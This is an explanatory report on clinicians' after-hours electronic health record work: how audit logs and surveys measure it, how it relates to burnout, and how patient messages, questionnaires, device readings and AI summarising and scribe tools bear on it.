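# After-hours clinical documentation, patient-reported data and AI summaries

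## What clinicians do with patient data, and where AI comes in

Clinical documentation is the written record that doctors, nurses and other clinicians keep of the care they give. Most outpatient clinics in rich countries keep it in an electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read and write patient records, order tests and answer messages. Clinicians do some of this work outside scheduled or normal working hours, in the evening, at weekends or on days without appointments, often without pay. A growing share of it starts with something a patient sent, such as a question, a completed questionnaire or a month of blood pressure readings.

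Hospitals and clinics now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise charts and the information patients send, draft replies and write visit notes. Vendors and health systems promote these tools partly as a way to reduce clinicians' after-hours work. Whether they do, and at what risk to patients, may differ from tool to tool because each one affects a different part of the clinician's day.

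### The record and the portal

ONC's *Patient Engagement Playbook*, a guide from the US government's health information technology office, lists what an EHR may contain: demographic data, the progress notes that clinicians write at each visit, medications, vital signs, medical history, immunisations, laboratory results and radiology reports. Patients see part of this record through a patient portal, a secure website where they can typically also write to clinicians, fill in forms, request repeat prescriptions and book appointments. According to ASTP/ONC, the same office under its newer name, 65% of people in the United States had been offered access to an online record and had used it in 2024, up from 25% in 2014. The most prominent commercial portal is MyChart, from the EHR company Epic. Epic holds 43.7% of the American market for hospital EHRs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands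 AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

Some of a patient's record is structured data, stored in fixed fields such as diagnosis codes, potassium levels, and drug names and doses. Software can sort, count and graph this data. The rest is unstructured data, such as notes, letters, reports and patients' messages, which somebody has to read before it can be used. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) describes clinical codes as a small part of the record, alongside free text that can run to thousands of words. A search function can help, but it can also miss the entry that matters.

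### One visit, step by step

Work on a visit starts with chart review, in which the clinician looks through earlier notes, test results and letters from other clinics before the patient arrives. Shemtob and colleagues estimated how long a thorough reading takes. British general practitioners wrote 70 invented patient records, each with ten consultations spread over at least two years, and their colleagues timed themselves reading them. The median time was 7 minutes 8 seconds and the longest was 20 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for a standard appointment in British general practice.

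American primary care visits are longer, but time for reading records is still tight. In *More Tethered to the EHR*, Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2024) followed 141 primary care physicians at the University of Wisconsin, who saw about 15 patients in every eight hours of scheduled clinic. Reading 15 records at the British pace would take 105 minutes. The Wisconsin physicians logged about 63 minutes of chart review per eight scheduled hours, although the EHR's timer misses some reading because it stops after five seconds without a click or keystroke.

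Clinicians often type while they talk with the patient. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) observed 211 visits over a shared screen at the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for military veterans. An in-person visit lasted 24 minutes on average, and the clinician worked in the EHR for 35% of it. The share was 46% for telephone visits, where the patient cannot see the clinician. Deeds and colleagues suspect that clinicians limit their computer use when a patient is in front of them, and that in-person and video visits therefore leave more work to do afterwards.

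Most of what remains is the note, the clinician's account of what the patient said, what the examination found and what should happen next. Besides informing the next clinician, notes serve billing, quality measurement, regulatory compliance and protection against malpractice claims, which *Mitigating Clinician Information Overload* (Shetgaonkar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) lists among the reasons notes grow long. In a four-hour session, the veterans' clinicians spent 34 minutes on notes between visits, 10 on chart review and 9 on orders. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) found the same ranking nationally in the Epic records of 200,081 American physicians, with 2.3 hours of note-writing per eight hours of scheduled patient care, 1.1 hours of chart review, and 0.8 hours each for orders and the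 inbox.

Orders are instructions for care, such as prescriptions, blood tests, scans and referrals. Primary care paediatricians did only 8% of their order entry outside clinic hours, compared with 13% to 16% of their inbox work, note-writing and reading, according to *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours*. A likely reason is that families need the prescription or test before they go home.

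Messages keep arriving after the patient has left. In the last year of the Wisconsin study, each physician received about 24 telephone calls, 15 requests for medical advice through the portal, 14 prescription messages and 12 test results for every eight hours of scheduled clinic. Physicians spent 71 minutes on the inbox screens over the same amount of scheduled time, not counting time spent looking things up elsewhere in the EHR to answer. Looking things up can be most of the work of answering a message. In *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* (2026), a study of hospital clinics in Ontario, a rheumatologist describes finding the patient's record, reading the last follow-up note and opening a separate provincial system for the blood results, all for one message, and says "it's like I'm doing a medical assessment at the end of the day".

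Clinicians need the patient present for the conversation and, in practice, for many of the orders. They can do notes, chart review and messages without the patient, so they can put these tasks off when appointments run back to back. Roughly two fifths of EHR time in the national sample fell outside clinic hours. According to an article from Washington University in St. Louis, an AI note-writing tool ended two such habits among the university's physicians, "pre-charting the night before" and finishing notes at home at 10 p.m. The causes lie partly outside the clinic. *Using a New Model of Electronic Health Record Training* (2021) cites clerical work resulting from regulation, the growing volume of data in each record, and the rapid rise in portal use during the COVID-19 pandemic.

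### What patients send

Patient-reported data is whatever patients say or record about their health. Messages are the simplest form. They are free text, so it is hard to tell a question about a refill from a description of chest pain without opening the message.

In a questionnaire, patients answer fixed questions, often on a scale. Many questionnaires measure what clinicians and regulators call patient-reported outcomes. The eCQI Resource Center's *Patient-reported outcome (PRO)* defines these as reports on a patient's health that come directly from the patient, without interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. Psychiatry has relied on questionnaires for decades. For *Clinician Perspectives and Design Implications in Using Patient-Generated Health Data*, Wu, Xin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 12 psychiatrists and psychologists at an American teaching hospital and reconstructed their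 usual routine. A new patient fills in an intake form. The clinician reads it alongside the EHR, interviews the patient, and settles on a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Between visits the patient does "homework", which may include tracking mood or sleep, and at the next visit they review the results together and adjust the plan.

In that routine, somebody will look at the data at an upcoming appointment. Questionnaires that patients complete at home may have no such scheduled review. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology* (2026) points out that in cancer care, an answer that crosses a preset severity threshold triggers an alert, while other answers may wait until the next appointment or never be seen by a clinician.

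Symptom diaries, such as food diaries, pain journals, seizure logs and migraine records, are less structured. Patients keep them on paper or in an app and mix numbers with remarks. According to earlier research cited in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), people with irritable bowel syndrome who bring in records of meals and symptoms often find that the clinician has no time to go through them.

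Patients collect the largest quantities of data with home and wearable devices, such as blood pressure monitors, scales, glucose sensors, and watches that count steps and estimate sleep. This is usually called patient-generated health data, but the US government page *What Are Patient-Generated Health Data?* uses the term more widely, for any health-related data that patients or their caregivers create, record or gather to help address a health concern, including symptoms and health history. The narrower sense, data that apps, wearables and home devices record outside the clinic, is more useful for thinking about workload, because device readings can be numerous and hard to interpret. A patient who measures blood pressure twice a day produces about 730 readings a year. Pakianathan and colleagues note that manufacturers store readings in different formats that often do not connect to clinical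 systems, and that clinicians who read laboratory results with ease may be less sure of the charts in a consumer app. Shetgaonkar and colleagues add that consumer devices may not have gone through the validation that clinical equipment requires, and that a flat battery leaves a gap in the data.

### What a language model does when it summarises

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, one word or word fragment at a time. To produce a summary, software gives the model the source documents and an instruction. Shemtob and colleagues, for example, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for a paragraph of about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. If the source includes device readings, software must first convert them into text or another form the model can process. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization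 Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) distinguish extractive methods, which select sentences from the source, from abstractive methods, which paraphrase it in new sentences. The tools now sold to clinics mostly use abstractive methods. These can condense a dozen notes into a few readable lines, but they can also leave out a relevant fact (an omission) or state something the source does not support (a fabrication).

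### Four uses of AI

Product names are a poor guide to what these tools do. Epic's assistant, Art, for example, summarises charts, drafts messages to patients and writes visit notes. The table groups the uses by input and output.

| Use | Takes in | Produces | Step it could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of patient-reported data | Messages, questionnaire answers, diaries, home and wearable readings | A short account of symptoms and trends | Reading what the patient has sent, before a visit or in the inbox |
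| Chart summary | Notes and results already in the EHR | A short account of the patient's history and recent care | Chart review |
| Drafted reply | A patient's message, sometimes with parts of the record | An answer that the clinician edits, sends or discards | Answering messages |
| AI scribe | The conversation during the visit | A draft of the clinical note | Writing the note |

Summaries of patient-reported data are the least developed of the four. Of the 30 studies of clinical summarisation that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, 17 used radiology reports, and only one relied solely on forms that patients had filled in. A prototype by Pakianathan and colleagues shows a year of invented data on physical activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep for people at risk of heart disease. Beside the charts, a language model wrote bullet points that picked out trends and unusual values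 and compared them with World Health Organization recommendations. It also wrote an overall summary that drew on all four kinds of data. The clinician could choose a period from one week to one year, and the text changed to match.

Chart summaries are already widely used. Epic says its version is used more than 16 million times a month. It gathers information from across the chart to help a clinician prepare for a visit, and it can include notes from other health organisations, which are easy to overlook. Clinicians have written or signed most of the chart, so someone has usually already seen any fact the summary leaves out. A summary of a patient's diary may look similar on the screen, although quite possibly no clinician has ever read the diary itself.

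Some AI tools draft replies to patient messages in the clinician's inbox. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), a Dutch general practitioner who was unsure how to answer a patient's online request describes putting the question to an AI tool, rewording its answer in friendlier language and sending it. Tools inside the EHR place a draft next to the message, so the clinician doesn't have to copy it over. Similar drafts can start from a test result instead of a message. At the Texas health system Memorial Hermann (2026), Art drafts a plain-language explanation while the clinician reviews laboratory or imaging results, and the clinician edits it before it goes to the patient, who may not have asked anything yet.

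An AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the note, which the clinician then has to read and correct. Epic's scribe also suggests orders based on the conversation, and clinicians can rearrange the note by voice, for example by asking for the history of the present illness as a bulleted list.

Vendors have begun to combine these uses. In August 2026 Epic presented a redesigned appointment called the Ergo Visit. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was live at Ochsner Health in Louisiana and with five physicians elsewhere. Before the appointment, an AI assistant called Emmie talks with the patient in MyChart. Emmie and Art then propose a list of topics for the physician, Art summarises the record, and the scribe drafts the note from the conversation. If a clinic switches on all of these tools at once and its physicians then log off earlier, the clinic can't determine from the change in hours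 alone which tool was responsible.

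## How much after-hours work there is and how it is measured

A clinic can ask its physicians whether they log off earlier, or it can estimate their hours from the EHR's audit log, which automatically records what each user does in the software. Hospitals keep this log mainly to check who has opened whose record. It gives a rough estimate of working time, and the total depends on several choices the analyst makes.

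### From clicks to minutes

Each entry in an audit log records a user, an action and a time, for example that a particular physician viewed the notes at 8:14 p.m. The 56 paediatricians in *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* generated about 1.5 million entries in one month, or roughly 1,400 per physician per working day. To turn entries into minutes, an analyst adds up the gaps between consecutive entries, leaving out any gap too long to count as work. The limit is called the idle cut-off.

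*Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026) uses an inactivity cut-off of one minute. Signal, the Epic reporting tool that produced most of the figures below, uses five seconds. Suppose a physician opens a specialist's letter, reads it for 40 seconds without touching the mouse, clicks to the next page, and then telephones the patient for five minutes. A one-minute cut-off counts the reading but not the call, while a five-second cut-off counts almost none of either. Signal may therefore understate the time a clinician saves by having less to read.

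The review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reports that researchers increasingly use vendors' ready-made measures. Pauly, Stafinski and colleagues point out in *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* that raw logs probably give the most precise picture, but are expensive to analyse and require specialist skills.

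### Fixed hours or the clinic's timetable

The analyst must also decide which minutes count as after hours. Pajama time is based on fixed hours. *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics* defines it as EHR use between 5:30 p.m. and 7 a.m. and on weekends. Another measure, time outside scheduled hours, depends on each clinician's appointments. On a day with visits, it counts any EHR use more than 30 minutes before the first visit or more than 30 minutes after the last one.

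The table uses a hypothetical physician who sees patients from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on a Wednesday and clicks or types steadily whenever she is in the EHR.

| Time | What she does | Pajama time (minutes) | Time outside scheduled hours (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30–7:00 a.m. | Reads charts at home | 30 | 30 |
| 8:30–9:00 a.m. | Reads more charts at the clinic | 0 | 0 |
| 9:00 a.m.–3:00 p.m. | Sees patients and writes notes over lunch | 0 | 0 |
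| 3:00–3:30 p.m. | Writes notes | 0 | 0 |
| 3:30–5:00 p.m. | Answers messages at her desk | 0 | 90 |
| 5:00–5:20 p.m. | Telephones two patients | 0 | 0 |
| 8:00–9:00 p.m. | Finishes notes at home | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **180** |

The totals differ by the 90 minutes she spends on messages in the afternoon. If her employer sets that time aside for desk work, pajama time is closer to her unpaid hours. If she is paid only for appointments, time outside scheduled hours is closer. Neither total includes her working lunch.

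On Thursdays she sees patients from noon to 7 p.m. She spends 40 minutes in the EHR during the visits after 5:30 p.m. and another 30 minutes finishing notes before she leaves. This gives her 70 minutes of pajama time and no time outside scheduled hours. An hour of notes on Saturday also counts as pajama time, but not as time outside scheduled hours, because that daily measure covers only days with appointments. Holmgren and colleagues measured time on days without appointments separately and called the two measures together "work outside of work".

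Which group seems to do more after-hours work can depend on the measure. The Alberta surgeons in Pauly and colleagues' study averaged 39.9 minutes of pajama time a day, while medical specialists who spent more than half of their working time on patient care averaged 32.4. The order was reversed for time outside scheduled hours, which averaged 33.9 minutes for the surgeons and 54.5 for the medical specialists.

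The choice of measure can also change whether an improvement shows up. If a physician moves an hour of notes from 8 p.m. to 4 p.m., after her last patient has gone, her pajama time falls by an hour but her time outside scheduled hours stays the same. She may well feel better off even though she is working just as long.

### What both measures miss

Both measures miss any work a clinician does outside the EHR, including telephone calls, paper forms, conversations with colleagues and thinking about a difficult case. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid and colleagues had an observer shadow 20 emergency physicians in Los Angeles for one shift each in 2019. The physicians spent a median of 41 minutes on the telephone and 73 minutes talking with staff, which their EHR activity would not have shown. After the shift, the researchers had only the EHR log, which showed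 a median of 1.3 more hours in the EHR but could not show calls. They also called this "pajama time", although they counted any EHR use within 48 hours after the shift, at the hospital or at home.

*In 1st physician job, how much of your week will be spent* (Smith, 2025) reports that the 30-minute margins around clinic hours can hide up to an hour of additional work a day. It describes a study of more than 186,000 American physicians, in which a median of 33.2 hours of appointments made up a 40-hour week once EHR work outside appointments was included. That leaves 6.8 hours for the EHR, or about 12 minutes for every hour of appointments. If the work hidden in the margins, idle time and telephone calls were also counted, a 40-hour week in primary care might include only 26 to 28 hours of appointments.

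Logs can also overcount after-hours work. A clock-based measure includes the work a doctor on call at 9 p.m. is expected to do. In Murphy's *Another challenge for resident physicians*, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) says he seldom opens the EHR after a shift except to follow up on things for his own knowledge.

### What the logs show

Holmgren and colleagues studied the largest sample, a national one with records from November 2021 to April 2022. For every eight hours of appointments, the average physician spent 1.2 hours in the EHR outside clinic hours on days with appointments and 1.3 hours on days without any. The standard deviations, 1.4 and 1.9 hours, are larger than the averages. Because hours can't be negative, this suggests that many physicians do little after-hours work and some do a great deal.

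Time spent in the EHR varied widely by specialty. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, infectious disease physicians spent 8.4 hours in the EHR, endocrinologists 7.7, primary care physicians 7.3, orthopaedic surgeons 3.3 and anaesthetists 2.5. Christine Sinsky, a co-author who works at the American Medical Association (AMA), suspects that many specialties built around procedures have hired staff to help with orders, notes and messages.

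In *Five physician specialties that spend the most time in the EHR* (Robeznieks, 2024), Sinsky says primary care physicians did 2.7 of their EHR hours outside appointments. That is barely more than the average for all physicians, although primary care physicians' total EHR time was about a quarter higher. Sinsky describes these hours as personal time and, in many ways, "uncompensated labor". The data can't fully support this, because Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether an employer had set some of those hours aside for EHR work.

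Differences within a specialty can be as large as those between specialties. *Specialty and Operator Status Influence Electronic Health Record Use Variation* (2026) covers 2,516 clinicians at one American academic health system. In its department of medicine, clinicians who performed operations or other procedures averaged 21.8 minutes of pajama time, compared with 29.2 minutes for those who did not. Across the health system, pajama time was similar for the two groups.

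Whether full-time or part-time physicians spend more time in the EHR depends on whether that time is measured per week or relative to appointment hours. In *Association of Primary Care Physicians’ Ambulatory Full-time Equivalencies With Time*, physicians with a full or nearly full clinic load spent a median of 925 minutes a week in the EHR, compared with 720 for those at around half load. But for every eight hours of appointments, the half-load group spent 418 minutes and the full-load group 293. Messages and results still arrive on days when a part-time physician sees no patients, which may explain some of the difference.

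Counting after-hours work per appointment gives another ranking. *Quantifying the impact of telemedicine and patient medical advice request messages* (Mandal, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,716 physicians in New York. Specialists averaged 9.6 minutes of work outside working hours per appointment, and primary care physicians averaged 8.8.

Berg reports in *For office-based physicians, gender inequity pops up in the EHR* that women in a New England network of 318 physicians spent 41 more minutes a day in the EHR than men in 2018–2019, including 10 more minutes outside scheduled hours. The gap persisted after the researchers accounted for specialty and hours worked, and the women saw slightly fewer patients on average.

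The best evidence on change over time outside the United States comes from Alberta, where the public health service began introducing a province-wide Epic system in 2019. Pauly and colleagues followed 71 specialists at a teaching hospital in Edmonton until July 2022. After-hours work grew in every group, even as the specialists gained experience with the software. Between the first and last three months of data, surgeons' pajama time rose from 30.1 to 47.3 minutes a day, and their time outside scheduled hours rose from 31.2 to 43.6. For medical specialists with heavier clinical loads, pajama time rose from 26.9 to 34.8 minutes a day, and time outside scheduled hours rose from 43.1 to 56.4.

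The study doesn't show that the new EHR caused the increase. Appointments per day also rose, the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted clinics for much of the period, and Epic's tool had no pajama time data for the first year. The specialists had also volunteered, and there are no figures from before the change. The study does show that familiarity with an EHR is not enough to reduce the hours. Similarly, Murphy reports that 622 residents at the University of Alabama at Birmingham became quicker in the EHR over a year without spending less time on it outside working hours.

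Few log figures come from outside North America. Pauly and colleagues describe their study as one of only a few from health systems outside the United States. They also cite a comparison of Epic's customers in several countries, which suggests that national circumstances strongly influence EHR use.

Most log studies cover only physicians, but *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners* also covers advanced practice practitioners, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients and write notes much as physicians do. In primary care, physicians worked 7.8 minutes a day longer outside scheduled hours than advanced practice practitioners. In the medical and surgical specialties, physicians worked 8 to 9 minutes less. The schedule-based measure is harder to apply to hospital nurses, because they work shifts and have no appointment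 lists. It could work for therapists in outpatient clinics, who have appointments, but the large log studies described here leave therapists out.

### What clinicians report

Surveys usually produce higher figures. In the AMA's 2024 survey, 22.5% of physicians said they spent more than eight hours a week on the EHR outside normal working hours, up from 20.9% in 2023 (Berg, 2025, *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*). Another 24.5% reported two hours or less. The survey received nearly 18,000 responses from more than 100 health systems and other organisations that chose to take part. Because the participants can change from year to year, the rise of 1.6 percentage points may reflect a change in who answered. The AMA had reported the same share above eight hours for 2022 and 2023.

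A 2019 government survey of office-based physicians had a more representative sample. *QuickStats* (2021) reports that 91.0% of them documented care outside office hours. About 41% spent one to two hours a day on it, 24% more than two and up to four hours, and 8.6% more than four. The average was 1.84 hours a day, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians spending nearly 2 hours a day on EHR tasks outside work*. A 2025 survey of 920 physicians by the staffing company CHG Healthcare and Hanover Research found an average of 15 hours a week of administrative work outside scheduled shifts, according to Becker's ASC's *Physician work demands, broken down*. That figure includes work outside the EHR, and CHG has a commercial interest in the subject.

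Of 9,653 family medicine residents in the United States, 32.3% reported spending three or more hours a night on their clinic's EHR (HealthDay, 2026). The certifying board surveyed them after their annual examination in 2024, and 99% responded, so selective response is unlikely to explain the figure (Newswise, *After-hours electronic health record use associated with resident physician burnout*, 2026). *Pajama Time* (Barr, Peterson and Fleischer, 2024) reported a similar share, 33.6%, from a survey a year earlier with a 41.2% response rate, and found no difference between brands of EHR.

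Three hours a night is far more than the after-hours work logged for practising doctors. *Cluster Analysis of Primary Care Physician Phenotypes for Electronic Health Record Use* grouped 173 primary care physicians by their patterns of use. The group with the most after-hours work logged a median of 6.8 EHR hours for every eight hours of appointments. They did a median of 21% of this, or about 1.4 hours, outside working hours. The paediatricians measured against their actual schedules averaged 0.8 hours per working day. Residents are slower than experienced physicians, so some of the gap may be real.

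Some of the difference between survey and log figures is probably due to how the time is measured. A clinician who sits down at 8 p.m. and closes the laptop at 10 will report two hours, while Signal drops every pause of more than a few seconds. People may also remember their worst evenings most clearly. Pauly and colleagues cite an earlier American study in which physicians recorded their after-hours work as it happened and reported 53 minutes a day, close to several log-based results. This suggests that memory inflates the survey figures, although the studies covered different physicians and years.

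In a trial of a new tool, comparing logs from the same clinicians before and after they start using it measures change better than asking them, because most of what the logs omit will be missing both times. Asking clinicians is the better way to learn how much of their evening they spend working.

### Burnout and task load scales

Trials of AI tools often measure clinicians' burnout and task load as well as how long they work. Burnout usually means emotional exhaustion, often together with depersonalisation, a sense of detachment from patients. Task load is a score of how demanding and effortful the work feels. Researchers use several questionnaires for each.

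| Scale | What it contains | Range | Usual threshold for burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maslach Burnout Inventory, emotional exhaustion | Nine statements, rated by how often they apply | 0–54 | 27 or more |
| Maslach Burnout Inventory, depersonalisation | Five statements, rated the same way | 0–30 | 10 or more |
| Two-item screen | One question on exhaustion and one on detachment | Never to every day | Either one at least weekly |
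| Mini-Z burnout question | A choice of five descriptions | 1–5 | 3 or more |
| Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, burnout part | Ten questions, averaged | 0–4 | 1.33 or more |
| NASA Task Load Index | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration | 0–100 | None |
| Physician task load | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort, added together | 0–400 | None |

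A drop of 10 points is a tenth of the NASA scale but only a fortieth of the physician task load scale. The two-item burnout screen uses a threshold, so a resident whose exhaustion falls from once a week to once a fortnight leaves the burnout group, while one whose exhaustion falls from daily to weekly stays in it. Thresholds also make percentages from different questionnaires hard to compare.

### Does after-hours work cause burnout?

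Clinicians who work longer in the evening are more likely to report burnout. In the 2023 survey of residents, 65.0% of those with high pajama time had symptoms of burnout, compared with 49.5% of the others. For the larger 2024 survey, HealthDay reports an odds ratio of 1.61 for residents with three or more evening hours compared with those with fewer, after adjustment for residents' characteristics. If half of the residents with fewer hours had burnout, this odds ratio would mean that about 62% of those with three or more did. Examination scores also fell steadily as reported hours rose.

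An older survey of more than 25,000 physicians found a similar association. The review *Impact of Electronic Health Record Use on Cognitive Load and Burnout* reports that physicians who charted for five hours a week or less outside working hours were twice as likely to report lower burnout as those who charted for six hours or more. Physicians who thought their organisation had handled the EHR's introduction, training and support well were also twice as likely to report lower burnout. The researchers concluded that better support could reduce burnout "regardless of the time physicians spend on after-hours charting" (quoted in Jercich, *After-hours charting significantly associated with physician burnout*).

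All of these are correlations. An overfull clinic could cause both late notes and exhaustion, and an exhausted doctor may write more slowly and finish later. In the residents' survey, the same person estimated the hours and rated the burnout on the same day, so a bad month could raise both answers. One sign that workload matters is that third-year residents, who spend more time in clinic than second-years, reported more "pajama time". Newswise quotes Wendy Barr, who led the study, as saying, "The more you're in clinic, the more pajama time you seem to have". This helps explain the evening hours, but it doesn't show whether the hours or the busy clinics exhaust residents.

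The AMA recorded burnout in 53% of physicians in 2022, 48.2% in 2023 and 43.2% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who spent more than eight hours a week on the EHR after hours stayed level and then rose, which fits poorly with a simple account in which after-hours work causes burnout. Burnout fell again in 2025, to 41.9%, according to *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026). Evening work could still harm individual doctors while recovery from the pandemic improved the average, but it evidently did not drive the national trend.

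The comparison between women and men appears to fit better. *What's behind the persistent gender gap in physician burnout*, by Berg, reports that 46% of women and 37% of men had burnout in the AMA's 2025 data, and women in the New England network had worked longer after hours than men. But the women in the AMA survey also felt less valued by their organisations, and ten extra minutes of work a day seems a small cause for a gap of nine percentage points.

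Logs avoid the problem of self-reported hours, but few studies compare them with burnout scores. *Electronic Health Record-Related Burnout* did so in a project to improve EHR use among clinicians at a single organisation. Sixteen of its 19 primary care clinicians had more than 60 minutes of after-hours activity, compared with four of 33 specialists. Yet primary care clinicians were no more likely than specialists to report burnout from the EHR. This is weak evidence against a link between after-hours activity and burnout, because the numbers are small and the burnout survey came before the project while the log data came after it.

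Showing that after-hours EHR work causes burnout would take an experiment. A health system could give a randomly chosen half of its physicians an hour of protected EHR time each day and track everyone's logged evening hours and burnout scores for several months. If both fell only in the group with protected time, the case for a causal link would be much stronger, though the extra hour might also help by leaving room for a break. Trials of AI tools have a similar complication, because a physician who no longer types through every visit may find the day less tiring, so her burnout score can improve even if she still works in the evening.

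## How patient messages, questionnaires and device readings become unpaid work

Messages, questionnaire answers and device readings can reach a clinic at any hour. Someone there has to read them, decide whether they require action and record the decision. Whether anyone pays for that time depends on the clinician's contract and, in the United States, on billing rules that few messages satisfy.

### The growth in messages

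American patients whose clinics use Epic sent an average of 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports these figures from a study of more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics. At these rates, a practice that handled all the messages from 10,000 patients would have received about 40 per working day in 2020 and 100 in 2025.

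The messages added to clinics' other work. Over the same years, office visits rose from 2.37 to 2.77 per patient per year and telephone contacts fell by only 6%, although messaging may well save some patients a visit. NYU Langone Health, whose researchers carried out the study, quotes its senior investigator, Michal Mankowski, as saying that care is "no longer tied to scheduled appointments during routine work hours".

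The Hospitalist (2024) repeats an older, common claim that patients' messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that each additional message added 2.3 minutes to a clinician's daily time in the EHR. The AMA puts the rise at 57%, according to *Patient Portal Communication and eVisits* (2025), a survey report from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Both numbers probably come from *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Holmgren, Downing and colleagues, 2021). The 157% may be the new level of messages as a percentage of the old one, which would mean a rise of 57%. The 153% in the newer study is a true increase, from 0.99 to 2.50.

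The 2.3 minutes is an average. A refill question may take seconds, but a new symptom in a patient with several illnesses may take 15 minutes. At that average, the 15 or so requests for medical advice that a Wisconsin primary care physician received for every eight hours of clinic would take about 35 minutes.

Patients write only some of the messages physicians receive. In *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*, cancer specialists received a total of 127.4 messages a week in 2019 and 151.6 in 2022. Patients started 10.0 of these in 2019 and 13.4 in 2022, so they accounted for about 3 of the 24 extra messages. In specialties like this one, halving the number of patient messages would still leave physicians with most of their inbox.

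### Who opens a message

The AAMC and Vizient, a company that advises hospitals, surveyed 40 American health systems. Most send patients' messages first to a clinical team's shared inbox, and a nurse or the patient's own physician then replies. Sorting matters because many messages don't need a physician. AJMC cites earlier research in which more than 30% of patient-initiated messages had administrative content. When sorting fails, physicians get these messages too, and *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* reports that physicians in Ontario hospital clinics complained about this.

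When a clinical question reaches the physician, she reads it, looks up the information she needs and writes an answer. The exchange stays in the record, but if she changes the treatment, she also has to write a new prescription, correct the medication list and perhaps order a blood test. If nobody opens the message, the patient may run out of tablets or wait at home while a symptom gets worse.

Patients have long tended to write when the clinic is closed. In *An Internet-Based Patient-Provider Communication System*, a 2005 trial, they sent 73% of their messages outside clinic hours. This mattered little then because volume was low, at one message a day for every 250 patients with access. The Ontario clinics also received a higher proportion of messages in the evening, and their staff answered many messages outside clinic hours.

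A message that arrives at 9 p.m. can usually wait until morning, but if the next day is full of appointments, the physician may not reach it until the following evening. The Ontario researchers add that without clear expectations about response times, professionals may feel they have to keep checking for messages.

### Questionnaires

Some health systems let patients with a common complaint fill in a questionnaire instead of describing it in their own words. A clinician reads the answers and replies with advice or a prescription. In the AAMC survey, 57% of health systems offered this service, and their staff disagreed about its value. One respondent found the questionnaires easy to respond to because they had already collected the necessary information. Another called them "too rigid and not very helpful".

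Questionnaires that track a long-term illness create a different task, because the patient has not asked for anything. If a clinic sends a symptom questionnaire to 200 patients every month, someone has to compare each set of answers with the last one, or set a threshold for alerts and respond to them. Most answers will probably need no action, but the clinic can't know which ones until a person or a program has checked them.

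*Attitudes of healthcare professionals and researchers* (Brückner, Sadare and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies of what professionals think of data from apps and wearables. Some of the studies cover questionnaire-like reports. In one, 12 physicians received reports from a programme that sent people with diabetes questions by text message. Only a quarter felt that the reports had affected the care they gave, although three quarters were willing to keep receiving them. In another, clinicians who used an app for rheumatoid arthritis said it captured symptoms they would otherwise have missed, but the study interviewed only two clinicians.

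### Device readings

Nearly half of American adults owned a wearable device in 2023, according to *Integrating Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices and Patient-Generated Health Data into Clinical Care* (Mak, Kinney and colleagues, 2025). Far fewer seem to bring the data to a doctor. Danish general practitioners in Brückner and colleagues' review said that only a few patients did, and the doctors treated a watch's heart rate record much like any other description of a symptom. Many clinics therefore still worry about overload from wearables more than they experience it.

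Many clinicians still worry that patient-reported data will add to their work. Of 22 British epilepsy professionals in the review, about two thirds thought digital tools useful for managing patients, half feared that going through the data would add to their workload, and 40% said the information was never or rarely used. French general practitioners were concerned about readings stored outside the EHR because they would have to open another system to see them.

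Mak and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. Only 3 of their 21 Veterans Health Administration participants expected wearables to take a lot of extra time in their practice. In interviews, however, participants raised concerns about staffing and about turning large amounts of data of uneven quality into something they could act on. They were also probably enthusiasts, since they had helped distribute Fitbit activity trackers to veterans and 17 owned a wearable.

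The relevance of the data may be a bigger problem than its volume. *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* (Hughes, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 419,297 Apple Watch users in which 0.52% were notified of an irregular heart rhythm, and 84% of those notifications were correct. A clinician who looked through everyone's data would have found nothing of this kind in more than 99 out of 100 people. Software can do that sorting, but its alerts also create work. A chest patch for people with heart failure correctly predicted 76% to 88% of hospital readmissions, typically about six and a half days ahead. Its specificity was 85%, so it also raised an alarm in about 15 of every 100 cases where no readmission followed, and someone has to telephone those patients too.

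*Clinical perspectives on wearable devices for pediatric cyanotic congenital heart disease* (Nossa, Lopalco and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 17 clinicians on a planned sensor for children with a rare group of heart defects. They favoured alerts at set thresholds and summaries over time, and did not want a continuous stream of readings.

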